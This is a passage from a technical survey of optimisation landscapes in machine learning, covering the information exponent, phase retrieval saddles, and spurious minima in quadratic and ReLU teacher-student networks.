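| $h_4$ | 2 − 2q⁴ | None | Zero Hessian, maxima |

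With the link h₃, gradient flow can get stuck at a degenerate equator even though the loss has no spurious minimum. The overlap changes at the rate 6q²(1 − q²), which is positive on both sides of the equator and zero on it. Flow that starts in the southern hemisphere therefore slows as it approaches the equator and never crosses it.

Even a strict equator makes it harder to compare the population risk with the empirical risk. The curvature there is zero in d − 2 directions, which violates the condition under which Mei, Bai and Montanari matched the stationary points of the two risks. *The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk* (Li, Tang and Wakin, 2019) establishes a correspondence without that condition and applies it to phase retrieval.

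### Increasing links

Many common links have no such problems because they are increasing. Since the derivative of $h_k$ is $\sqrt k\,h_{k-1}$, the slope of the loss has a second form:

$$L'(q)=-2\,\mathbb E\big[\varphi'(z)\,\varphi'(z^*)\big].$$

If φ′ is positive everywhere, this is negative at every latitude. The only stationary points are then the minimum θ* and the maximum −θ*, both non-degenerate, and two is the fewest a smooth function on a sphere can have. A non-zero $c_1$ alone does not guarantee this. For example, the link $h_1+h_2$ has a non-zero $c_1$, but it is a parabola that falls on one side and rises on the other.

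The argument used Gaussian inputs and unit vectors, but increasing links need neither. Mei and colleagues consider labels that are 0 or 1, with $\mathbb P(y=1)=\sigma(\theta_0\cdot x)$, and fit σ(θ·x) by least squares in a ball of radius r. They assume that σ is three times differentiable, with a positive first derivative and all three derivatives bounded. The inputs must have mean zero, tails no heavier than Gaussian and some variance in every direction, and $|\theta_0|$ must be at most r/3. They then compute the slope of the risk along the line from the true parameter $\theta_0$ to θ:

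$$(\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\nabla R(\theta)=2\,\mathbb E\big[(\sigma(\theta\cdot x)-\sigma(\theta_0\cdot x))\,\sigma'(\theta\cdot x)\,(\theta-\theta_0)\cdot x\big].$$

Because σ is increasing, the first and last factors have the same sign for every x, so the slope cannot be negative. The assumption on the variance makes the slope strictly positive away from $\theta_0$, so $\theta_0$ is the only stationary point in the ball. The proof also shows that the slope is at least a constant times $|\theta-\theta_0|^2$. The constant depends on r but not on the dimension, so the landscape has no nearly flat regions far from the minimum.

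### The information exponent

A random start in high dimensions has an overlap of size about $1/\sqrt d$, so training begins almost on the equator. Ben Arous and colleagues show that the time needed to leave it depends mainly on the information exponent, which is the degree of the first non-zero, non-constant term in the expansion of the population loss around q = 0. For a known link and the squared loss, it is the smallest k ≥ 1 with $c_k\neq0$. The ReLU max(0, z), the sigmoid and the identity have exponent 1, while z² and |z| have exponent 2. Subtracting 3z from z³ raises the exponent from 1 to 3, because z³ − 3z is a multiple of h₃.

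At the equator, the local tests detect a slope when the exponent is 1 and negative curvature when it is 2. When it is 3 or more, they detect neither, because both the gradient and the Hessian vanish.

The theorem concerns one-pass gradient descent, which takes one step per sample, never reuses a sample and rescales θ to length one after each step. Near the equator a step of size δ/d raises the overlap by about $(\delta/d)\,q^{k-1}$ on average, up to a constant. Starting from $q\approx d^{-1/2}$, the overlap reaches a fixed positive value after about

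- d/δ steps for k = 1, because the drift is constant;
- (d/δ) log d steps for k = 2, because the overlap grows exponentially;
- $d^{k/2}/\delta$ steps for k ≥ 3, because the drift is tiny at first and most of the time goes into the earliest growth.

Each sample also contributes noise, which limits the step size δ. After n steps the noise has moved the overlap by about $\delta\sqrt n/d$. To keep this below the initial overlap of $d^{-1/2}$, δ must be at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$. Substituting the largest such δ into $n=d^{k/2}/\delta$ gives $n=d^{k-1}$.

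The rigorous result assumes that the population loss is strictly decreasing in q between 0 and 1, and that the noise in the gradient of a single sample satisfies moment bounds. Both assumptions hold for a known link with Gaussian inputs, under the growth condition above, if the label noise has a finite moment of order slightly above four. When the algorithm starts from a random point in the northern hemisphere with a suitable step size, the overlap tends to 1 if $n \gg d$ for $k = 1$, $n \gg d(\log d)^2$ for $k = 2$, or $n \gg d^{k-1}(\log d)^2$ for $k \geq 3$. It stays near the equator if $n \ll d$ for $k = 1$, $n \ll d \log d$ for $k = 2$, or $n \ll d^{k-1}$ for $k \geq 3$, where the result for $k \geq 3$ also requires a limit on the step size.

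For exponents of 2 or more, this initial search uses almost all the samples. In simulations with d = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues used 300,000 samples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z when starting from a random point. For either link, 1.5 million samples were enough when the runs started at an overlap of 0.5, and these runs closely followed gradient descent on the population loss.

The restriction to the northern hemisphere can matter even when the exponent is even. The link $h_2+0.5\,h_3$ has exponent 2, but from the southern hemisphere the population dynamics lead to the spurious minimum at −θ*. Ben Arous and colleagues regard the restriction as harmless for even exponents, by symmetry, but this is right only near the equator, unless the link itself is even. The exponent measures how flat the loss is at the equator, so a landscape with a low exponent can still have bad minima.

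A high exponent need not mean that the problem is hard, either. Suppose the labels are noiseless, with $y=h_3(\theta^*\cdot x)$. The learner can cube them and fit the link $h_3^3$ instead. This link is odd and its first coefficient is $324/6^{3/2}\approx22$, so the loss decreases from the south pole to the north pole and the equator is no longer flat. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-Statistical Tradeoff?* describes lower bounds that allow for such transformations. They replace the information exponent with a "generative exponent" $s^*$, roughly the smallest information exponent that transforming the labels can achieve. Within the statistical-query framework, where an algorithm can access the data only through imprecise averages, any polynomial-time method needs at least on the order of $d^{s^*/2}$ or $d$ samples, whichever is larger.

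### Wrong links and learned links

If the learner fits a link g with coefficients $b_k$ to labels from a different link φ, the loss becomes a constant minus $2\sum_k b_kc_kq^k$. The products $b_kc_k$ can be negative, so the loss no longer has to decrease towards the signal in the northern hemisphere. Ben Arous and colleagues give an example in which the loss is a constant plus q⁴ − q². Its minima lie at overlaps of ±0.71 and all have the same loss, so the landscape is benign, but none of them is at the signal. In a more extreme case, a learner fits a straight line to labels z² − 1. The loss is then the same at every θ, so its gradient is zero everywhere.

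Learning the link along with the direction removes the spurious minima, at the price of a flatter equator. For a fixed direction θ, the best function of θ·x has coefficients $c_kq^k$, and the loss that remains is

$$\bar L(q)=\sum_{k\ge1}c_k^2\,(1-q^{2k}).$$

All powers are now even, so the loss decreases from the equator to both poles whatever the coefficients are. For $h_2+0.5\,h_3$, the south pole is no longer a spurious minimum, because the learner can fit the mirror image of the link there. But the exponents have also doubled, so the expansion at the equator starts with q⁴ instead of q², and the strict saddles have become degenerate. Only links with $c_1\neq0$ have negative curvature at the equator.

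In *Learning Single-Index Models with Shallow Neural Networks*, Bietti, Bruna and colleagues (2022) prove that a network can have nearly this idealised landscape. Its ReLU neurons share one trainable direction θ and have frozen random biases, and its output weights are trained with a penalty λ on their squared length. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and a Lipschitz link (its slope is bounded) with a finite sum $\sum_k k^4c_k^2$ and a finite fourth moment of its second derivative. If λ is small enough and the number of neurons is at least of order (1/λ) log(1/λ), then with high probability over the biases every stationary point of the population risk has θ = ±θ* or θ orthogonal to θ*. The required width does not depend on d.

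Because the saddle is degenerate, an algorithm that only finds a point passing the two local tests might stop at the equator. Bietti and colleagues therefore first train θ alone, with the output weights fixed at small random values, and then train everything together. While the output weights are fixed, the loss near the equator varies like $q^k$ rather than $q^{2k}$, where k is the information exponent.

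Some of this holds without Gaussian inputs. If the distribution of the inputs is the same in all directions, the loss on the sphere still depends only on q, though the power series changes. Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig (2023), in *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data*, extend the analysis to cases where this symmetry fails. They still assume that the link is known, and give conditions under which stochastic gradient descent recovers the direction efficiently.

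### Phase retrieval without a length constraint

So far θ has had length one. In phase retrieval the learner often does not know the length of the signal, and θ can be any vector. Taking |θ*| = 1 for convenience, the loss is the mean of $((\theta\cdot x)^2-(\theta^*\cdot x)^2)^2$. The mean of (θ·x)⁴ is 3|θ|⁴, and the mean of (θ·x)²(θ*·x)² is |θ|² + 2(θ·θ*)², so

$$F(\theta)=3|\theta|^4+3-2|\theta|^2-4(\theta\cdot\theta^*)^2.$$

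The gradient and Hessian are

$$\nabla F=(12|\theta|^2-4)\,\theta-8(\theta\cdot\theta^*)\,\theta^*,$$

$$\nabla^2F=(12|\theta|^2-4)\,I+24\,\theta\theta^\top-8\,\theta^*\theta^{*\top}.$$

If θ·θ* is not zero, the gradient can vanish only when θ is parallel to θ*. The condition then becomes 12|θ|² − 4 = 8, which gives θ = ±θ*. The only other stationary points have θ·θ* = 0. They satisfy (12|θ|² − 4)θ = 0, so either θ = 0 or |θ|² = 1/3.

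| Stationary points | F | Curvature along θ* | Other curvatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 3 | −12 | −4 |
| θ orthogonal to θ*, with \|θ\|² = 1/3 | 8/3 | −8 | 8 along θ, otherwise 0 |
| θ = ±θ* | 0 | 24 | 8 |

The landscape is benign, with two global minima, a local maximum at the origin and a sphere of strict saddles orthogonal to the signal. *The Local Landscape of Phase Retrieval Under Limited Samples* (2023) describes the population risk the same way.

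At the saddles, d − 1 of the d curvatures are positive or zero, and only the one towards the signal is negative. This suggests a test that uses a single number instead of the whole spectrum. The signal-direction test computes the curvature towards θ* and rules out a stationary point as a local minimum if that curvature is negative. For phase retrieval the curvature is

$$\theta^{*\top}\nabla^2F(\theta)\,\theta^*=12\big(|\theta|^2+2(\theta\cdot\theta^*)^2-1\big).$$

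It is negative inside an ellipsoid that contains the origin and all the saddles but neither of the global minima, so no local minimum can lie in that region. Requiring it to be nonnegative, together with the zero gradient, is enough to prove that all local minima are global. F has a lowest point because it grows like |θ|⁴, and the only points that satisfy both constraints are ±θ*, where the loss is zero. An algorithm cannot check the inequality without access to θ*, but we can use it in a proof. Maillard and colleagues impose the same condition when they count the minima of random finite-sample landscapes.

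Sun, Qu and Wright (2016), in *A Geometric Analysis of Phase Retrieval*, prove the corresponding result for complex signals and complex Gaussian measurements. The global minima then form a circle, because multiplying the signal by a complex number of length one leaves the data unchanged. The saddles are again orthogonal to the signal and have negative curvature towards it, but their squared length is 1/2 instead of 1/3. (A figure caption in the paper places the saddles at length $1/\sqrt2$ for real data too, but the calculation above gives $1/\sqrt3$.)

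The two cases fit one formula. In the real case, F can also be written as

$$F(\theta)=m\,\|\theta\theta^\top-\theta^*\theta^{*\top}\|^2+(|\theta|^2-1)^2$$

with m = 2, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The complex case has m = 1. For any positive m, the saddles have squared length 1/(1 + m) and curvature −4m towards the signal.

McRae (2026), in *Phase retrieval and matrix sensing via benign and overparametrized nonconvex optimization*, turns this structure into a condition on the measurements that involves no probability. The mean squared difference between the fitted and true measurements must be at least 1 − δ_L times the expression for F above. In addition, the matrix $\frac1n\sum_i(\theta^*\cdot x_i)^2x_ix_i^\top$ must have no eigenvalue above 1 + m + δ_U. If the measurements are free of noise and

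$$3m(m+2)\,\delta_L+2(m+1)\,\delta_U<m(m+2)-2,$$

then every point with zero gradient and no negative curvature equals the signal, up to sign or phase. Setting δ_U = 0, this allows δ_L to be as large as 1/4 for m = 2 and 1/9 for m = 1, so the real problem has more room for error. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Even with both errors at zero it requires m to exceed 0.73, although the exact function F is benign for every positive m.

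McRae also shows that extra parameters can help. Instead of a vector θ, the learner optimises a matrix X with p columns, so that $XX^\top$ approximates $\theta^*\theta^{*\top}$. For real Gaussian measurements with unlimited data, the sufficient condition becomes 2(p + 3) > 6, which already holds for p = 1 and gains slack with each further column. With finite data the gain is less certain, because the lower bound on the loss must hold for all matrices with p columns, not just for vectors.

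Losses with kinks can have the same population geometry. On the unit sphere, the amplitude loss $(|\theta\cdot x|-|\theta^*\cdot x|)^2$ corresponds to the link |z|, which is even and has $c_2^2=1/\pi$. The loss therefore has no spurious minimum, and its curvature at the equator is −4/π towards the signal. *Phase retrieval via overparametrized nonconvex optimization* (McRae, 2025) studies the version with extra parameters. Wang and colleagues find that, without a length constraint, the mean of |(θ·x)² − (θ*·x)²| has a maximum at the origin, where all curvatures are −2, and a sphere of saddles orthogonal to θ* with radius about 0.44. The curvature at those saddles is about 1.57 along θ and −1.57 towards the signal. At ±θ* the population risk has a kink rather than a smooth minimum, and it rises at a rate of at least 2/π with distance from the nearer minimum.

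## Teacher-student networks: quadratic and ReLU neurons

In phase retrieval, the learner fits a single neuron with the activation z², and McRae's extra columns amount to more neurons of the same kind. With at least as many of these quadratic neurons as input coordinates, the landscape is benign for every dataset, and the proof requires only the two local tests. By contrast, the landscapes of networks with ReLU neurons, which compute max(0, z), can have spurious minima even with unlimited Gaussian data and labels from a teacher of the same size.

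### A proof from curvature alone

Let f be a smooth convex function of a symmetric d × d matrix, and let U be a matrix with d rows and N columns. The function to minimise is

$$g(U)=f(UU^\top).$$

The function g(U) = f(X), where X = $UU^\top$, is usually not convex in U. Its gradient is 2∇f U, where ∇f is the gradient of f at X, a symmetric matrix. So U is stationary exactly when ∇f U = 0.

Suppose the columns of U are linearly dependent, so that Uz = 0 for some unit vector z. Choose any vector v in d dimensions and move U in the direction $vz^\top$. The cross terms contain Uz and vanish, which leaves

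$$(U+t\,vz^\top)(U+t\,vz^\top)^\top=X+t^2\,vv^\top.$$

To second order in t, g therefore changes by $t^2\,v^\top\nabla f\,v$. If the Hessian of g has no negative eigenvalue, $v^\top\nabla f\,v$ cannot be negative for any v. Now compare U with any competitor W, of any width, with columns $w_k$. Since f is convex and ∇f U = 0,

$$f(WW^\top)\ \ge\ f(X)+\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla f\,(WW^\top-X)\big)=f(X)+\sum_k w_k^\top\nabla f\,w_k\ \ge\ f(X).$$

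So U is a global minimum.

If instead the columns of U span the d-dimensional space, ∇f U = 0 implies ∇f = 0. Since f is convex, it is then at its global minimum. When N ≥ d, at least one of these two cases applies, because N columns that don't span the space must be linearly dependent. Every stationary point is therefore a global minimum or a strict saddle.

In phase retrieval with unlimited data, the direction towards the signal alone was enough to rule out bad minima. The proof here uses every v and requires no signal. It also compares a local minimum directly with each competitor, so it need not assume that a lowest point exists.

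### Quadratic networks on any dataset

A network with activation z² and all output weights equal to one computes

$$\sum_{j=1}^N (u_j\cdot x)^2=x^\top UU^\top x,$$

where the $u_j$ are the columns of U. The output is linear in X, so the squared training loss is a convex function of X, and so is any other loss that is convex in the output. With N ≥ d, the empirical risk is therefore benign for every dataset. The inputs need not be Gaussian, and the labels need not come from a teacher. The same holds for the population risk whenever it is finite and smooth. Fixed positive output weights other than one make no difference, because $a_j(u_j\cdot x)^2$ equals $(\sqrt{a_j}\,u_j\cdot x)^2$. With a one-neuron teacher, this is overparameterised phase retrieval.

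Fixed output weights of both signs require more neurons. If the columns for neurons with positive output weights are linearly dependent, the test gives $v^\top\nabla f\,v\ge0$ for every v. If the columns for neurons with negative output weights are dependent, it gives the reverse inequality. With at least d neurons of each sign, either one group's columns span the space or both groups' columns are dependent, and ∇f = 0 either way. Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee proved a result of this kind in 2018 for arbitrary data and a width of at least 2d.

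Du and Lee showed in the same year that far fewer neurons can suffice if the training loss includes a small random penalty $\mathrm{tr}(CUU^\top)$. A stationary point then satisfies

$$\Big(C+\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,x_ix_i^\top\Big)U=0,$$

where the numbers $r_i$ depend on the errors on the n samples. If the N columns of U were independent, the matrix in brackets would have at least N zero eigenvalues. That amounts to N(N+1)/2 equations for only n unknowns $r_i$. When there are more equations than unknowns, a randomly chosen C almost surely leaves no solution, so the columns must be dependent and the curvature test applies. A width of √(2n) is enough. For 5,000 samples that is 100 neurons, however large d is. In the regime with n = αd, the required width grows only like √d. The guarantee concerns the penalised empirical risk, though, and does not automatically extend to the loss without the penalty.

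### Training the output weights too

If training also adjusts the output weights, spurious minima return at every width. Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, give an example in which the labels are positive for every non-zero input. If all input weights are zero and all output weights are negative, the network outputs zero, and no small change to the weights can make the output positive anywhere, since the output weights stay negative. The loss can only stay the same or rise, so the point is a local minimum. A network with positive output weights can fit the labels exactly, so this minimum is not global.

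One can still escape such a point along a path that never goes uphill. While the input weights are zero, changing an output weight from negative to positive leaves the loss unchanged, and then the loss can fall. The relevant property is the absence of spurious valleys, which means that from any point, some path leads towards the global minimum value without the loss ever rising. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna proved this in 2019 for widths of at least d(d+1)/2, and Arjevani and colleagues reduced the requirement to d.

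Gradient flow does not always follow that path. Arjevani and colleagues show that it keeps $a_j^2-|u_j|^2/2$ constant for each neuron, where $a_j$ is the output weight. If this quantity starts positive, $a_j$ never changes sign. If it starts positive for every neuron, all the output weights start positive, and the labels are negative, then gradient flow either diverges or ends at a point that is not a global minimum. When the initial signs are random, such a start becomes less likely as the width grows.

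### Fewer neurons than input dimensions

For standard Gaussian inputs, one can work out the population risk at any width. Let T be the matrix of a quadratic teacher, with eigenvalues σ₁, …, σ_d, and let $S=\sum_j a_ju_ju_j^\top$ be the student's matrix. The expected squared error is

$$2\,\mathrm{tr}\big((S-T)^2\big)+\big(\mathrm{tr}(S-T)\big)^2.$$

Arjevani and colleagues classify all the stationary points of this function over the matrices of rank r, assuming that T has full rank and distinct eigenvalues. Each corresponds to a choice of r eigenvectors of T. The student keeps those eigenvectors, but shifts their eigenvalues by

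$$c=\frac{\text{sum of the omitted eigenvalues}}{r+2},$$

which partly compensates for the missing trace.

Rotating the student from a kept eigenvector i towards an omitted one j changes the loss in proportion to $(\sigma_i+c)(\sigma_i-\sigma_j)$, so the curvature is negative if this product is negative. At a local minimum, neurons with positive output weights must therefore take the largest eigenvalues of T, and neurons with negative output weights the smallest.

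Arjevani and colleagues tested this with d = 5, three student neurons and teacher eigenvalues −4, −2, 1, 3 and 5. Of the ten stationary points of rank three, two are minima. The global minimum keeps −4, 3 and 5 and has an expected squared error of 10.4. The other keeps −4, −2 and 5 and has an error of 26.4. To get from the worse minimum to the better one, a neuron would have to change the sign of its output weight, losing its useful contribution on the way.

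This obstacle is absent if the teacher's output weights are all positive and the student's are positive and fixed. Only the set of largest eigenvalues then gives a local minimum, so every local minimum is global at any width, even when the student has fewer neurons than the teacher. This result assumes Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. The result for N ≥ d needs neither assumption.

The Gaussian assumption matters a great deal here. For some other input distributions with independent, identically distributed coordinates, Arjevani and colleagues prove that the rank-one problem can have $(3^d-1)/2$ stationary points instead of $d$, which is 121 instead of 5 at $d = 5$. This count includes all stationary points, so it does not show how many are bad minima. In their experiment with 50,000 samples and 1,000 training runs, training produced 5 distinct students with Gaussian inputs and 42 with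 uniform inputs on [−1, 1]. Part of this difference may come from slower training, because the uniform inputs were smaller and the learning rate was the same.

### What extra quadratic neurons do for speed

*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher with M orthogonal neurons and a student with N ≥ M neurons, trained on Gaussian inputs with a fresh sample at every step. The number of neurons stays fixed as the input dimension d grows, so the student has far fewer than d neurons. For a small learning rate, training follows gradient flow on the population risk.

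The student first adjusts the lengths of its weight vectors, then lingers near a saddle where they are all orthogonal to the teacher's. For d = 1,000, M = 3 and N = 6, the Hessian at this saddle has 18 negative eigenvalues, 21 positive ones and 5,961 that are zero. Each student neuron has one descent direction towards each teacher neuron, which makes only 18 descent directions out of 6,000.

Adding neurons to the student barely shortens the escape time. With a learning rate proportional to the student's width, the loss reduction grows like $e^{16t/M}$, and the student's width affects only the factor in front. For a teacher of width 3, doubling the student's width from 3 to 6 raises that factor by about 16%, which shortens the escape by about 2% if the initial overlaps are around 0.01.

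The global minima form a continuous set, because replacing U by UR leaves the output unchanged for any rotation R. When the teacher has more than one neuron, training can therefore recover the teacher's function but not its individual neurons. Bocchi and colleagues find that gradient flow ends at the zero-loss point closest to where it started.

### Where the proof breaks down for ReLU

A ReLU network with positive output weights shares part of this structure, because its output is a sum of functions max(0, v·x) and the squared loss is convex in the output. Suppose all output weights are fixed at one and one neuron is idle, with a zero weight vector. Changing this vector to tv, for small t > 0, adds t max(0, v·x) to the output. At a local minimum this cannot lower the loss, so the average product of max(0, v·x) with the residual (the student's output minus the label) is zero or positive for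 every v. For each active neuron the average product is zero, because otherwise lengthening or shortening its weight vector would lower the loss. The convexity inequality from the quadratic case then shows that the local minimum is global among ReLU networks of any width with positive output weights. This holds for the population risk and for any dataset.

The step from dependent columns to an idle neuron fails for ReLU networks. In a quadratic network, if Uz = 0 and R is a rotation with z as its first column, then UR gives the same output as U and its first neuron is idle. Such rotations generally change the output of a ReLU network.

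Take two neurons with the same weight vector w, and move them apart to w + tv and w − tv. This is the same move as $vz^\top$ in the quadratic proof, up to scale. The sum of their outputs changes by

| Activation | Change in the sum of the two outputs |
|---|---|
| z² | 2t²(v·x)² |
| max(0, z) | max(0, t\|v·x\| − \|w·x\|) |

For quadratic neurons, the change affects almost every input and has the form of a new neuron pointing along v. For ReLU neurons, the change is zero except in a thin wedge around the plane w·x = 0, where the neuron switches on. Non-negative curvature therefore constrains the residual only near that plane. In a finite dataset, the wedge usually contains no samples once t is small. The curvature in this direction is then exactly zero, so the second-order test gives no information about the residual.

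### Spurious minima with orthonormal teachers

Safran and Shamir proved in 2018 that ReLU teacher-student networks can have local minima that are not global. They considered the population risk with Gaussian inputs, output weights fixed at one, and a teacher with at least six neurons whose weight vectors are orthonormal. The student had the same width as the teacher, so it could reach zero loss.

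Their proof was computer-assisted. They used gradient descent to find a candidate point, then computed bounds on the gradient, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue and the third derivatives near it. If the gradient is tiny and the curvature clearly positive, the loss is higher everywhere on the surface of a small ball around the candidate than at the candidate itself. The lowest point in the ball therefore lies in its interior and is a local minimum. A positive lower bound on the loss throughout the ball shows that this minimum is spurious.

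*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) sorts these minima into families. In each family, some student neurons are anti-aligned, meaning they point roughly opposite to the teacher neurons they should match. The identity max(0, −z) = max(0, z) − z helps explain why this can be stable. A neuron that points exactly opposite to its teacher neuron produces the right output apart from a linear function, and the other neurons can partly compensate for that function by adjusting their weights. At the minimum, this compensation cancels the gradient that would otherwise turn the neuron around.

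To find the minima, Huang and colleagues write the population gradient flow in terms of the inner products between weight vectors. They assume that the matrices of these products have a symmetric block structure, with one block for the anti-aligned neurons and one for the rest. The resulting loss values match those at which simulated training stops. The classification depends on this assumption and on numerical solutions, so it does not rule out minima with a different structure.

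They also ran the dynamics from 10,000 random starts for a teacher with 17 neurons:

| Anti-aligned neurons at the end | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

One extra neuron eliminates the family with a single anti-aligned neuron, but families with two or more remain. About 19% of the runs with 18 neurons ended outside the categories in the table. The benefit of a second extra neuron is less certain than the table suggests, because in a separate comparison of optimisers in the same paper, gradient descent with 19 neurons had a success rate of only 77.5%. The rate was 99.48% when training also adjusted the output weights.

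The idle-neuron argument partly explains why the extra neuron helps. If one adds a neuron with zero weights to a student stuck at a spurious minimum, moving the new neuron's weights in some direction must lower the loss. Huang and colleagues saw this in simulations, where students of the teacher's width returned to the minimum after a small random push, while wider ones moved away. But the minima that survive at width 18 are new configurations in which the extra neuron is active too, not copies of the old minima with an idle neuron attached.

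### Two neurons

With only two neurons on each side, this trap does not arise as long as the teacher neurons are at most 90° apart. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, prove this for the population risk with Gaussian inputs, teacher weight vectors of length one and all output weights equal to one. They classify every stationary point at which both student weight vectors are non-zero. Apart from the global minimum, in its two orderings, there are only strict saddles:

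- both student vectors lie on the line that bisects the angle between the teacher vectors;
- both lie outside the teachers' plane, as mirror images of each other in that plane.

The proof first shows that at a stationary point, the two student vectors together can leave the teachers' plane in at most one direction, which reduces the problem from d dimensions to three. A symmetry argument then reduces the case outside the plane to an equation for one angle, which has exactly one solution.

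The theorem excludes points where a student vector is zero, because the loss is not differentiable there. Li and colleagues also prove that gradient flow from almost every starting point avoids these points and reaches the global minimum. When the student vectors start small, both neurons first turn towards the bisector and approach a saddle where they coincide. For teachers at 90°, the steepest descent direction at that saddle has curvature −0.60 and moves the neurons apart within the teachers' plane. Directions that separate them outside the plane have half that curvature.

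The paper also gives an angle of 127.5°, but for a simpler loss that measures only the correlation between the student's output and the labels. Up to that angle, the bisector is the best direction for both neurons under this loss, which explains why they first move together. This result does not extend the theorem on the squared loss beyond 90°.

The signs of the teacher's output weights also affect whether spurious minima exist. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* studies a teacher and a student with two ReLU neurons each and no biases, given unlimited Gaussian data and an optimiser that always sets the student's output weights to their best values. If the teacher's output weights have the same sign, all minima are global. If they have opposite signs, there are also spurious minima in which both student neurons align with the same teacher neuron and leave the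 other unmatched. Fewer initialisations lead to these minima as the angle between the teacher neurons grows.

This rule does not carry over to larger networks trained on finite data. In the same paper's experiments with up to 16 teacher neurons, the hardest teachers had output weights of one sign and weight vectors within a narrow cone, while the easiest had output weights of mixed signs and weight vectors in widely spread directions. These runs do not isolate the effect of sign, because the similarity of the teacher neurons and their biases also varied.

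### Minima that survive at every width

Extra student neurons do not always remove the bad minima, however many are added, although the results for orthonormal teachers might suggest otherwise. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, using a teacher with two-dimensional inputs and three neurons of output weight one, pointing at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. With Gaussian inputs, the population risk has a spurious minimum at every student width from three upwards.

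They first certify a minimum for three student neurons with a refined version of Safran and Shamir's method. They then split one of the neurons into several with the same direction w, sharing its output among them. The loss can then fall only if moving these copies apart lowers it. At this minimum, moving them apart raises the loss because of the sign of the residual near the neuron's switching line, so the wider student is still at a local minimum. This minimum is flat because the copies can share the output in different ways without changing the loss.

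Very wide students of this kind must contain copies. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that in two dimensions, a stationary point with positive output weights has at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has neurons. With a three-neuron teacher, a student with 100 neurons has at most six distinct directions at such a point.

Adding a linear skip connection works where adding neurons does not. The connection adds a trainable term b·x to the network's output. Because max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2, this term can absorb the linear part of every neuron, leaving the activation |z|/2. This activation is the same for w and −w, so a student neuron whose weight vector points opposite to the teacher's no longer causes an error.

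Zimmermann and colleagues prove that with the skip connection, every local minimum of the population risk with non-negative student output weights fits the teacher exactly. They assume that the student is at least as wide as the teacher, that the teacher's output weights are positive, and that the teacher's weight vectors lie in a common plane, but they allow inputs of any dimension. They also provide a version of the proof checked by the proof assistant Lean.

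The proof shows that at any such minimum, the active student neurons also lie in the teacher's plane. Each neuron then corresponds to a line through the origin of that plane. At a spurious minimum, student and teacher lines would have to alternate around the circle, which is impossible if the student has more neurons than the teacher. If the numbers are equal, the loss has a direction of negative curvature at the alternating arrangement, so it is not a minimum. Lines in higher dimensions have no such ordering, and the corresponding result is still a conjecture. A proof of the conjecture would cover the orthonormal teachers of Safran and Shamir if the student had a skip connection.

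### ReLU networks on finite data

For finite datasets, Zimmermann and colleagues prove a weaker version of their theorem, for minima that are the lowest points within a fixed distance r in parameter space. Under the same remaining conditions as the population result, for each r, the training loss is zero at every such minimum once the inputs approximate a Gaussian distribution closely enough. The proof is by contradiction and gives no explicit sample size, so it gives no threshold for the sample ratio α. The result also does not rule out spurious minima that are lowest only within a smaller distance.

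A different approach for finite data divides the parameter space into regions by which neurons are active on which samples, and counts the regions that contain bad minima. For the plain training loss on n samples in d dimensions, Karhadkar and colleagues showed in 2024 that a width of order n/d makes regions with differentiable spurious stationary points rare. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, study the same loss with weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the parameters. They need a width of order min(n^d, 2ⁿ), up to a logarithmic factor, for almost all regions to contain a global minimum and no spurious one. With 100 samples in 10 dimensions, that is about 10²⁰ neurons instead of about 10.

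The proof needs a large width to make a randomly chosen region likely to be good. Some best network has at most n + 1 active neurons, and a region is good if it includes neurons with the same activation patterns. A random region is likely to include them only if the network has enough neurons to sample nearly all the possible patterns. Boursier and colleagues use orthogonal inputs to show that a smaller width does not suffice in general. Without the penalty, there are many more global minima, because every network that fits the data exactly is one. Adding a small penalty leaves only the exact fits of nearly minimal length competitive.

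Both counts treat all regions equally, although some occupy much more of the parameter space than others. Training can also end at a spurious minimum even when almost all regions are free of them, as Boursier and colleagues show for gradient flow on the penalised loss from small initial weights.

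## From unlimited data to a finite sample

Training minimises the empirical risk, so a proof that the population risk is benign is not enough. One usually also proves uniform convergence, meaning that with enough samples the gradient and Hessian of the empirical risk are close to those of the population risk at every θ simultaneously. For many smooth losses this method works once n exceeds d by a logarithmic factor. Phase retrieval needs a more careful argument, and for a loss with kinks the method can fail however large n is.

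### Why stationary points survive a small change

Mei, Bai and Montanari assume that the population risk is strongly Morse. Li and colleagues, in their paper on degenerate risks, take this to mean that there are positive numbers ε and η such that every Hessian eigenvalue is at least η in absolute value wherever the gradient has length at most ε. Suppose the empirical gradient is everywhere within ε/2 of the population gradient, and every eigenvalue of the difference between the two Hessians is at most η/2 in absolute value.

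Where the population gradient is longer than ε, the empirical gradient is longer than ε/2, so the empirical risk has no stationary points there. The remaining points form separate regions with small gradients. Inside one region, no eigenvalue of the population Hessian can pass through zero, so the number of negative eigenvalues is the same throughout. The empirical Hessian differs from the population Hessian by at most η/2, which is too little to change that number. Therefore, all stationary points of either risk in the region have the same index.

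The population risk and the empirical risk have the same number of stationary points in the region, which can be shown by gradually blending the first into the second. The gradient never vanishes on the region's boundary during the blending, so no stationary point can enter or leave. Inside the region, a stationary point can appear or disappear only where the Hessian of the blended risk has a zero eigenvalue, and this Hessian never has one.

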